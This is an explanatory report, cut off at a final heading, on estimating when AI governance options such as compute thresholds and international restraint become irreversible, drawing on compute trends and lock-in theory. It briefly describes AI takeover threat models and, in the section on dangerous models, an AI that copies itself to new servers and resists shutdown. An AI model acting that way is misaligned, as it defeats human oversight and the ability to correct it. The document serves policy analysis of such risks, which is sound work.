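# Estimating when choices about AI governance become irreversible from forecasts of compute and capability

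## What a governance window is and how its closing is dated

Governments can take some measures on AI only for a limited time. A rule that would be cheap and effective this year may be expensive, ineffective or impossible in a few years, because chips have spread or someone has already built what the rule was meant to prevent. Researchers estimate how long a measure will stay available using forecasts of computing power, AI capability and how much society will rely on AI.

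*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would require a licence for AI training runs above 10^25 arithmetic operations and ban those above 10^27. Such a rule is enforceable because a run of that size normally takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can find the data centres that house them.

The law could come too late even if a parliament can still pass it. Better methods might let developers train an equally dangerous model with less computing, below the limit. Owners whom no government tracks might hold enough chips to train one. Or a company might already have trained the dangerous model. A licence for training would then no longer help, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*.

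### The terms

A measure's governance window is the period in which a government can still adopt the measure and have it work. The window ends at the closing date, which is always uncertain. Lead time runs from the decision to act until the measure is in force and working, so it includes drafting, negotiating and building any equipment inspectors need. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect minimal versions of verification to take months and more robust ones a few years, provided a national government makes the work a priority.

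A point of no return is a threshold after which no decision can restore the lost option. It can come years before the visible event. In the short 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo dates a takeover to the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so, even if no AI yet holds political power. In one of the essay's scenarios, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Kokotajlo allows that influence may decline over several years, with no single day that marks its loss.

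A point of no return also depends on which governance measures are available. It may be too late for licensing of training to work, but still possible to use a more intrusive scheme that monitors the chips running finished models. It therefore makes little sense to ask when "the window for AI governance" closes without specifying the measure. Some closed windows also reopen. Barnett classes states' refusal to admit foreign inspectors as reversible, but continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse.

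Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to change for a long time. Philosophers mostly use the word for the whole future, meaning who holds power and which values rule. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, describes a dominant state that trains an AI to enforce a constitution, stores copies of it in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that its successors have not drifted. MacAskill finds lock-in awkward to define, because a definition that requires escape to be impossible leaves out rulers who could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world locks in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and are significantly less uncertain afterwards. This definition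 sets no exact threshold for lock-in, since "notably" and "significantly" are matters of degree.

Losing a single policy option is much less serious than locking in the whole future. A country that can no longer license training runs still has other laws and may find another route to the same end. Many such losses could together lock in the future, but no single one would. Most dated estimates concern single options. For the whole future, MacAskill offers only the judgement that the expected variance in its value will fall by about a third this century, which is of little use as a deadline.

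### Impossible, costly or useless

People mean different things when they say a window has closed. One meaning is that nobody can carry out the measure. A treaty requiring rivals to delete a dangerous model and prove they have done so is close to impossible to carry out today. The weights of the leading open models (the numbers that make up the trained system) take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training scatters copies over many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

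Sometimes the measure remains possible but requires giving up more. If rival states stopped trusting the devices that monitor AI chips, they could still switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the economic benefit of every model those chips were running, including harmless ones.

A measure can also stop working while it remains in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways this can happen to a limit on training. Without crossing the limit, a developer can run a finished model for longer on each question, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level at which a policy loses its effect. This kind of closing is the easiest to miss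 because the text of the law doesn't change. It can also come well before the measure becomes impossible, so a forecaster who waits for impossibility will date the closing too late.

### Compute and algorithmic progress

Most of the dated estimates are based on compute, the computing power used for AI. Training compute is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute above which a rule applies. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take 16,000 H100s about a week, or 1,000 H100s about sixteen weeks. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August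 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training creates a model and inference runs the finished one. A training threshold covers only the first.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Most authors count better training data as part of it. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for this progress. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in last year's terms. The same improvement lets a poorer developer match last year's 10^25 FLOP result with 10^24 FLOP.

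Researchers dispute how fast this happens. An older estimate, based on models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, fitted lines through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and got a factor of 16 or 60, depending on how he averaged the lines. He forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence shoddy.

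*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a second figure of 10× a year, but it measures something else, the growth of effective compute at the frontier. It multiplies the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5×), growing investment (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×) to get 11.25×, rounded down to 10×. Of these, only better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated for that level at 3× a year. Cheaper hardware and growing investment determine how many developers can afford to reach it.

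### The four steps

The basic method for dating the end of a window is short.

1. Name the measure.
2. Name the condition that would defeat it.
3. Forecast when that condition arrives.
4. Subtract the lead time.

As a formula:

latest safe start = closing date − lead time

Suppose the measure requires a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and training a dangerous model today takes at least 10^26 FLOP. (The second number is invented; nobody knows the real one.) The rule fails once that minimum has fallen tenfold, which takes log 10 / log g years if it falls by a factor of g each year. With a lead time of six months, the dates, in months from today, are as follows.

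| Algorithmic progress per year | Closing date | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | month 40 | month 34 |
| 3× | month 25 | month 19 |
| 10× | month 12 | month 6 |
| 50× | month 7 | month 1 |

Ho's 80% interval runs from 2× to 50×, so uncertainty about this rate alone moves the latest safe start by almost three years.

The first two steps can move the date as much as the forecast does. The example has a fixed threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators review thresholds at least once a year, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also considers thresholds that move automatically by a set rule. If the law let regulators lower the threshold step by step to 10^22 FLOP, the licence would last four years instead of one at tenfold progress.

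By then, though, a different condition might already have made the measure unworkable. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can identify a site with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but that the equipment at a site with 1,000 looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A thousand chips are enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in sixteen weeks. If any of several conditions could defeat a measure, its window closes when the first of them is met.

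### Chances instead of dates

Neither the closing date nor the lead time is a known number, so the useful question is how likely a measure is to arrive in time:

chance of being in time = P(closing date > today + lead time)

If Ho's best guess in the licence example is the median, and a tenth of the probability lies beyond each end of the interval, the window has a 10% chance of closing by month 7, a 50% chance of closing by month 12, and a 10% chance of staying open past month 40. A government that needs six months and starts today has a little over a 90% chance of finishing in time. If it waits until month 6 because it treats the median as its deadline, it has a 50% chance of being late.

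Aiming for the date by which the window has even odds of having closed would be acceptable if being late did no more harm than being early. If each month of lateness instead does nine times as much harm as each month of earliness, the best target is the date by which the window has only a 10% chance of having closed. Around that date, aiming one month later avoids one unit of harm nine times in ten and adds nine units one time in ten, so the expected gain and loss cancel. This monthly accounting does not fit an option that is permanently lost when the window closes, because missing it does a single large harm. In that case, waiting another month is too risky if the chance of the window closing during that month, multiplied by the value of the option, exceeds the benefit of the delay. If the option is worth a hundred times the benefit of a month's delay, a monthly risk above 1% is too high.

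Acting early also has drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls can be too strict as well as too loose, and a rule written early rests on less knowledge of what it regulates. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty with Scher and Abecassis, argues that governments should move early because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This argument is strong for preparation that imposes little burden, such as tracking where chips are, which is the sort of step *The Closing Window* recommends. It is weaker for an outright ban, which would have serious drawbacks if imposed years early.

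### Why the steps come from different places

Few sources carry out all four steps. Barnett names a measure and the developments that would defeat it, but gives no dates. Koopmanschap and Barten identify how small a site must be to escape detection, but not when dangerous training will fit inside a site that small. Ho and Scher estimate a rate without tying it to a particular law.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the whole method. In its model, two rival countries pause AI development while their stock of computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster the country that is behind could reach the frozen frontier if it secretly resumed development. It would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. That catch-up time, minus the delay in implementing a response, is the time the other side has to react. The catch-up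 time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth, and the agreement can no longer hold. Halving the cost of monitoring moves this date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the first day.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, with national payoffs that no evidence establishes. The example also sets the implementation delay to zero, so it omits the subtraction that matters most for policy. Interpolating between Gan's catch-up times gives an earlier date of about month 11 if the delay were just two months.

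An analyst has to combine separate literatures to work out when the window closes for an actual governance measure. Theory supplies the conditions that would defeat the measure. Compute trends, capability models, expert surveys and deployment figures help estimate when those conditions will arrive, and the record of past laws and treaties indicates how much lead time the measure needs.

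## Theoretical analysis of what makes a choice irreversible

Hardly any choice about how to run a society has been permanent, because rulers die, states lose wars, subjects rebel and inventions upset old arrangements. Hitler's regime, for example, was meant to last a thousand years and lasted twelve. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could remove all of these causes of change, so that an institution could keep one set of values for millions of years. Barnett deals with governments losing their ability to restrain AI development, a smaller loss that could come much sooner.

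### How one set of values could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not assume superintelligence, and allow that very stable institutions might become possible only some time after AGI arrives. The three steps of their argument concern preserving information about an institution's values, carrying out its intentions, and preventing disruption.

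To preserve its values, an institution needs a record that gives clear answers in situations its founders never imagined. Writing leaves too much out, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology raises. An AGI that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length could answer such questions, and engineers could keep it intact with error correction. If a computer holds five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day, the majority is wrong only when at least three copies flip on the same day. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the day, the chance of that is about one in 10^17. Further copies on other continents protect against fires and earthquakes, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy the record.

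The institution also needs staff who carry out its intentions. Today's regimes depend on soldiers and officials who have wishes of their own. AGI systems could replace them if someone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody has solved it, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a relatively easy version, because human-level systems would be enough. A dominant power could also ban rival AI and, without competitors, use very slow and expensive methods to check its own systems.

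Even a well-aligned system might drift, because it has to keep learning to be useful and learning could change its goals. Error correction would not prevent this, because it guards against accidental damage to data and the drift would come from the system working normally. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution restart the original system for every important decision, brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the answer. The institution could also reset its working systems often and have copies with less experience supervise those with more. If some argument kept corrupting the systems, the institution could forbid that line of thought. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

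In the third step, preventing disruption, they assume an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters would rarely threaten it. They cite an estimate that natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation this century, and AI systems running on nuclear power could outlast the dark years after an asteroid strike. To deal with rebels, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price has been falling for decades. Less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The main threat it could not plan for is a strong alien civilisation.

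Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third steps solid but are less sure of the second, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation that lasts only that long could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, though they are prepared to defend only a probability of "at least 20%".

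The second and third steps depend on each other more than this suggests. Alignment is easy only if the institution is dominant enough to ban rival AI, while the argument that it would stay dominant depends on an unlimited supply of aligned AI. An institution that already had both dominance and aligned AI could probably keep them, but a government that starts with neither has to compete with others while its own AI is still unreliable. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a ruling group could first secure a few decades of stability and use that time to develop the means for a few centuries. In that case, there may be no particular date on which lock-in happens.

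They do not claim that anyone will build such an institution. Perhaps almost nobody would want one whose goals they could never revise, or perhaps most people would come to similar values if they reflected for long enough. They also allow that lock-in might happen without a deliberate project, because values might settle by themselves if people stopped dying, technology stopped changing and anyone could easily align AI with any goal.

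One of Finnveden and colleagues' arguments concerns likelihood. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will eventually enter one. At 1% a year, the chance is 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. The conclusion fails if the yearly chance shrinks towards zero, for instance because people build strong safeguards against lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues reply that safeguards that worked for ever would themselves be a form of stability.

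### How likely lock-in is, and how soon

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill moves from what is possible to what is likely. He responds to people who think that the effects of present actions fade over long periods, and that anyone who cares about the distant future should therefore work only on preventing extinction. He argues that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot.

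The AI-enforced constitution and immortality are two of seven mechanisms by which MacAskill thinks society could settle. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People may also learn to design their successors' preferences, and a dictator who did so would need no surveillance, because no citizen would want to rebel. Strong self-modification would let believers make their faith unshakeable.

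These four mechanisms give people more control over the future. The other three remove sources of disruption. They are technology so advanced that little remains to be discovered, power concentrated in very few hands, and weapons that make territory much easier to defend than to conquer. Space settlement could also give defenders this advantage. If nobody can conquer a star system, its first settlers may keep it for ever.

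Countries could use the same technology to bind themselves. Two countries might agree that all their military and police AI will obey a treaty, and verify that it does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also covers commitments a country makes alone, such as an irrevocable threat to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating hurts the country. A treaty enforced by AI would be much harder to cheat on than an ordinary one, but also much harder to correct if its drafters had made a mistake.

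MacAskill's most useful idea for estimating when a choice becomes irreversible is "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that can secure ten years in power might use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. The point of no return could therefore come well before the technology for permanent rule exists, and he thinks it may already be possible to pass it. If he is right, estimates that use the arrival of AGI as the deadline are too late.

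This would be hard for the rulers to achieve, however. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, a regime would have a 48% chance of succeeding seven times in a row, which would let it last more than 2,500 years, but it would still fall eventually. To last forever, it would have to make each renewal safer than the one before, and reduce the risk quickly enough that the total remaining risk stayed small.

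MacAskill's estimate that variance will fall by a third means that about a third of today's uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be depends on how this century goes. He thinks most of the reduction comes from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He does not derive the figure from a model. A planner can't convert it into a probability of lock-in, because it is consistent with both a one-in-three chance that this century resolves all of the uncertainty and a certainty that it resolves a third.

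Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, gives a more usable number. It puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves at an accelerating rate because AI does the research, starts within ten years at over one in three. If the risk is the same every year, one in three over ten years is about 4% a year. The summary gives no derivation for this number either, and a particular policy need not stop working at the moment an explosion starts. For AGI itself, it cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which at the time gave a 77% chance by 2045.

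### The objection that nobody has shown such stability

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of blog posts that this century may be the most important in human history. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), he names lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of that case and calls his own treatment of it under-developed. He thinks technology could end ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and much of the disorder that governments cannot control today. He is less sure that it could end competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad.

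Karnofsky sees three possible ends to that competition. A few months' lead in AI could amount to centuries of scientific progress, enough for one power to dominate. The great powers could negotiate a division of the galaxy. Or settlements in space could be much easier to defend than to attack. If competition continues, the result might still be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings gradually taking over. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, one that almost nobody would have chosen. He finds it difficult to see what could prevent it without a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders. These conditions are nearly the same as Karnofsky's, so the arrangements that would let people choose their future would also make it easier for someone to lock it in.

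The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of an earlier book by MacAskill. He objects that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots". Immortal beings could also compete with one another indefinitely. Hanson concludes that the argument depends on a single AI suddenly leaping ahead of everyone else, which he doubts will happen.

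*AGI and Lock-in*, which came out a year later, gives a good answer on how values could be preserved. Nations change because their people do, and software mostly decays because programmers alter it or the systems around it change. An institution that kept the original version of its software, restarted it regularly and controlled its surroundings would avoid most of these changes. Only a dominant institution could do all this, though, and Finnveden and colleagues do little more than assume that one would emerge. MacAskill argues that during an intelligence explosion, even a small lead could soon become decisive. That is a forecast about the speed of AI progress and the gap between competitors, so theory cannot settle it.

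The objection therefore defeats any claim that lock-in is likely, but it is much weaker against the claim that lock-in is possible. Even that claim rests on engineering arguments about machines nobody has built. Karnofsky thinks most of his case would hold without lock-in, because the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different would still happen only once, and people could shape it only beforehand.

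Hanson also thinks that institutions strong enough to limit competition between countries and values are themselves a likely cause of lock-in. MacAskill's book favours such institutions because they would give humanity time to reflect. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises a similar concern about international limits on AI, many versions of which would tend to concentrate power. A government that uses such measures to protect one important option could therefore lose another.

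### How governments could lose the option of restraint

In a June 2026 paper, Barnett asks whether major governments could still stop further AI development if they came to believe it posed unacceptable risks. The answer depends on how they would try, so Barnett assumes a regime based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. States ban training runs above a compute threshold. They move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to make sure they go there too. They also restrict research that would let developers achieve more with less compute. Each state lets the others verify that it is doing all of this. People can keep using existing models, because Barnett considers none of them catastrophically dangerous.

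Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another that would, or be modified to do either. An AI that is only very good at AI research could qualify, and such a system may arrive well before one that could directly cause mass deaths. This definition makes the closing date earlier and harder to recognise. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a given system could set off dangerous AI development by itself, so it is hard to be sure that no existing model already meets the definition.

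Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could defeat the regime, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Pathway | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult |
| | Governments cannot track new chip production | Difficult |
| | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Possible |
| Erosion of thresholds | Training spreads across many small sites | Difficult |
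| | Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
| | New kinds of AI, or longer running of finished models, make training compute matter less | Almost impossible |
| | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| | Someone releases such a model | Almost impossible |
| | Someone releases an AI that can survive without human help | Almost impossible |
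| Political feasibility | Society depends on AI and the public supports it | Difficult |
| | AI companies gain influence | Possible |
| | States refuse international verification | Possible |
| | No credible threat deters violations | Possible |
| | Geopolitical changes make agreement harder | Difficult |

**Hardware governance.** Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, which makes it fairly easy to find. Even a small share of chips outside them could be dangerous. In a world with ten million AI chips, a government that could account for 99% would still be missing 100,000, as many as a frontier training run may need. Smuggled chips leave few records, and states that expect a ban might stockpile chips in advance. Even an honest state has to convince its rivals that it has no hidden chips, which is awkward if it keeps some of its chips at military sites. Barnett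 thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. States might also lose confidence in chip monitoring, and would then have to choose more intrusive or more costly checks.

**Erosion of thresholds.** Better algorithms could eventually make a threshold useless, even if regulators kept lowering it. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, regulators would have nothing practical left to monitor. Training spread over many small sites is more manageable, since governments could require monitoring of smaller clusters and use intelligence agencies to find them. Barnett thinks that, at the published rates of algorithmic progress, restraint would last at most a few months without some restrictions on research.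 Inspectors might enforce these by tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. This is conceivable because few people can currently advance the frontier, but it would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

**Political feasibility.** Companies will lobby against restraint, and the more a society relies on AI, the more clearly it will see what restraint would make it give up. Rival powers may find inspections intolerable, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. An agreement also needs believable penalties for cheating. Barnett is fairly optimistic that countries would enforce them, reasoning that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI programmes would probably be willing to act against others. At present, the United States and China could form the core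 of an agreement and bring in their allies. An agreement would be harder to reach if AI development spread to more countries or allies became more independent, and a war between the United States and China could rule it out.

### Why a dangerous model is so hard to take back

The three pathways that involve dangerous models all have the worst rating. Because a finished model can run on few chips, restricting its use means monitoring far more places than restricting its training. If the model can do AI research, whoever runs it can make further progress without a large training run. Inspectors would have to check what chips are computing as well as how many there are, and include small clusters that the original regime did not cover.

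Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. There are copies on the training chips, developers save further versions during training, and small doubts about each possible copy add up. If 1,000 machines or people had access to the weights, and inspectors could be 99% sure that each one, independently, had kept no copy, the chance that none of them had kept one would be about 0.004%.

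The developer also has the best opportunity to keep a copy, and a strong incentive to do so, since the model would be extremely valuable. Barnett concludes that creating such a model should trigger monitoring of everything its developer runs, along with surveillance to catch any attempt to move the weights. Even this could come too late if someone had moved a copy before the surveillance began.

Publishing a model that fits on an unmonitored cluster is even harder to reverse, because once thousands of people have downloaded it, no authority can stop them from using it. The extreme case is an AI that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report on the countermeasures that might remain, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even the pulses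 might fail, because some data centres are shielded against them.

### From a reversible refusal to an irreversible release

Barnett also marks which pathways may cause others and which only make others worse. In one chain, a state refuses international verification. Without inspections, other states cannot confirm that it has stopped the forbidden research, so the restrictions on research fail. Algorithms then keep improving until someone can train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to be monitored, and someone leaks or publishes the model. The chain can also reinforce itself, because a dangerous model that automates research makes the restrictions even harder to enforce.

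The state can reverse its refusal at any point. It could admit inspectors the day after the leak, and they might find no violations at any data centre, but by then admitting them would make little difference. The deadline for ending the refusal is the date by which algorithms have improved too far, which cannot be determined from a rating of the refusal alone. The same problem affects two other pathways with the mildest rating. The defeat of chip monitoring may lead directly to a dangerous model, and weak deterrence may lead to one through failed research restrictions.

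Eight of the other fourteen pathways may directly cause the development of a dangerous model, which is more than lead to any other item on the list. The arrival of the first such model is therefore the most important closing date for this regime, and many of the other developments matter because they bring it nearer or make it harder to prevent.

Barnett gives no probabilities for the links and no delays between steps, so the table shows how the option could disappear but not when. If each of the four steps from refusal to release had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would be completed about 24% of the time, compared with about 66% if each had a 90% chance.

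### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are one researcher's judgements. Barnett does not define the boundary between "difficult" and "almost impossible" or describe a repeatable procedure for assigning ratings. Some ratings also seem to conflict with the text. For example, Barnett rates the inability to track existing chips as "difficult" but writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

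The ratings also seem to confuse whether people can undo a development with whether they can still cope with it. Published methods for training across many sites are rated "difficult" and other improvements in algorithms "almost impossible", though both are equally hard to unlearn. The likely reason is that governments have more ways to counter distributed training. A closing date depends on whether people can still cope with a development.

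Despite these problems, everything in the worst category is clearly information, either methods people have learned or models they can copy. Governments can in principle seize chips, close factories and repair alliances, however painful that might be, but they cannot make people forget an algorithm. This part of the argument does not depend on a particular view of how dangerous AI is.

Barnett does have such a view. With Aaron Scher, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the default course of AI development has a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work concludes that the only path without unacceptable risk is for humanity to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. This view is a reason to look carefully at the judgements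 for which the 2026 paper has no figures, such as the claim that its recommendations would cost relatively little, but not a reason to doubt that model weights are easy to copy.

Barnett argues that governments wanting high assurance that nobody was cheating would need much the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it. Governments that accepted less assurance could rely on legal liability or company reports, which the spread of chips would not defeat in the same way. The fifteen pathways therefore make strict restraint unachievable but leave some weaker options open.

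### Whether governments should act early

Barnett advises acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what an AI will be able to do once it is trained, or how to tell whether a system could set off a dangerous chain of development. But a threshold that nobody can see might be a year away, thirty years away or already passed. Acting now is justified only if there is a substantial chance of passing it soon and the action costs little compared with what it protects. Suppose the option of restraint is worth 1,000 units, tracking chips costs 1 unit a year, and a ban on advanced training costs 100. If either measure would fully protect the option, tracking is worthwhile when the yearly chance of losing it is above 0.1%, while a ban needs a chance above 10%. If the option disappeared whenever an intelligence explosion began, MacAskill's estimate would imply a chance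 of roughly 4% a year, which would easily justify tracking but not a ban. These values are invented, but the two measures differ so much in cost that a government could be quite wrong about the risk and still reach the same decision on tracking.

Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on 1994 work by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who treated making an irreversible commitment with an uncertain outcome as exercising a financial option. Whoever commits gives up the chance to learn more first, so the expected benefit has to be larger than for a choice that can be undone. This counts heavily against training a model that nobody could reliably delete. It also counts against passing laws that would be hard to repeal. *Radical Optionality* similarly warns that governments acting too early may lock in badly designed rules.

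Most of Barnett's recommendations do well by this standard, because governments could later abandon them. Barnett wants governments to locate existing chips, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report what their models can do, and share information with rivals. Other proposals are more burdensome. New chips would work only if their location could be verified, and governments would restrict small buyers' direct purchases, so that these buyers rent computing power from large data centres instead. Barnett also wants export controls to keep chip production in few places, but the controls give excluded countries a reason to build their own factories, which could eventually disperse production.

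A forecaster can put dates on only some of the fifteen pathways. The number of chips, the compute needed for a given capability and the share of AI research done by AI can all be extrapolated from past measurements. A war between the United States and China or a government's decision to turn inspectors away doesn't follow a trend. A closing date based on compute alone assumes that no such event happens first.

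## Compute trends and how long limits on compute keep working

The spread of chips and the falling cost of training are the easiest of Barnett's fifteen pathways to measure. Chip makers report their sales, customs offices record shipments, and researchers can estimate the compute behind many published models. Analysts can use these figures to estimate how long a legal limit on compute would keep working. In a typical example, the estimate ranges from under two years to more than six, mostly because the yearly rate of algorithmic progress is disputed.

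### Why regulators can count compute

A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can block sales of advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations the chips perform. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, none of this holds for data, algorithms or finished models, which people can copy and send anywhere.

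Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

A regulator could therefore cover most of the world's chips by starting with five American companies, but the remainder is large. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many operations per second each can perform. The 29% outside the five companies comes to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for more than 350 clusters that could each complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a week. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes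 a significant minority of the world's compute to unspecified "other" customers. It also leaves out smuggled chips and does not track which country each chip is in.

Compute can be counted, but governments do not yet make full use of this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, and gives its developer extra duties. However, the developer supplies the number. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking such figures.

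### How fast compute is growing

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has been growing 4 to 5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though data on closed models are sparse after early 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate of 4.1× a year since 2010 for the most notable models.

Part of this growth has to fade, because training runs can't keep getting longer at the recent pace. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan reports an Epoch AI breakdown for frontier models since 2018, in which the number of chips per cluster grew 1.7× a year, the length of training runs 1.5× and the speed of chips 1.4×. After five more years of growth at that rate, a training run that now takes three months would take almost two years, and its methods would be badly out of date by the time it finished.

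The world's stock of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when ChatGPT's release set off a rush to buy chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Total capacity grew 2.6× in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would grow to about 52 million by the end of 2026. Not all of them would be running, because installation takes months. Of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, probably 12 to 16 million were operating then.

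The leading AI developers use less of this compute than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
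| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of an operating stock of 16 million. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grew about threefold. The leading developers have therefore been able to grow faster than the stock by taking a larger share of it, but that source of growth will run out.

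### How long the growth can last

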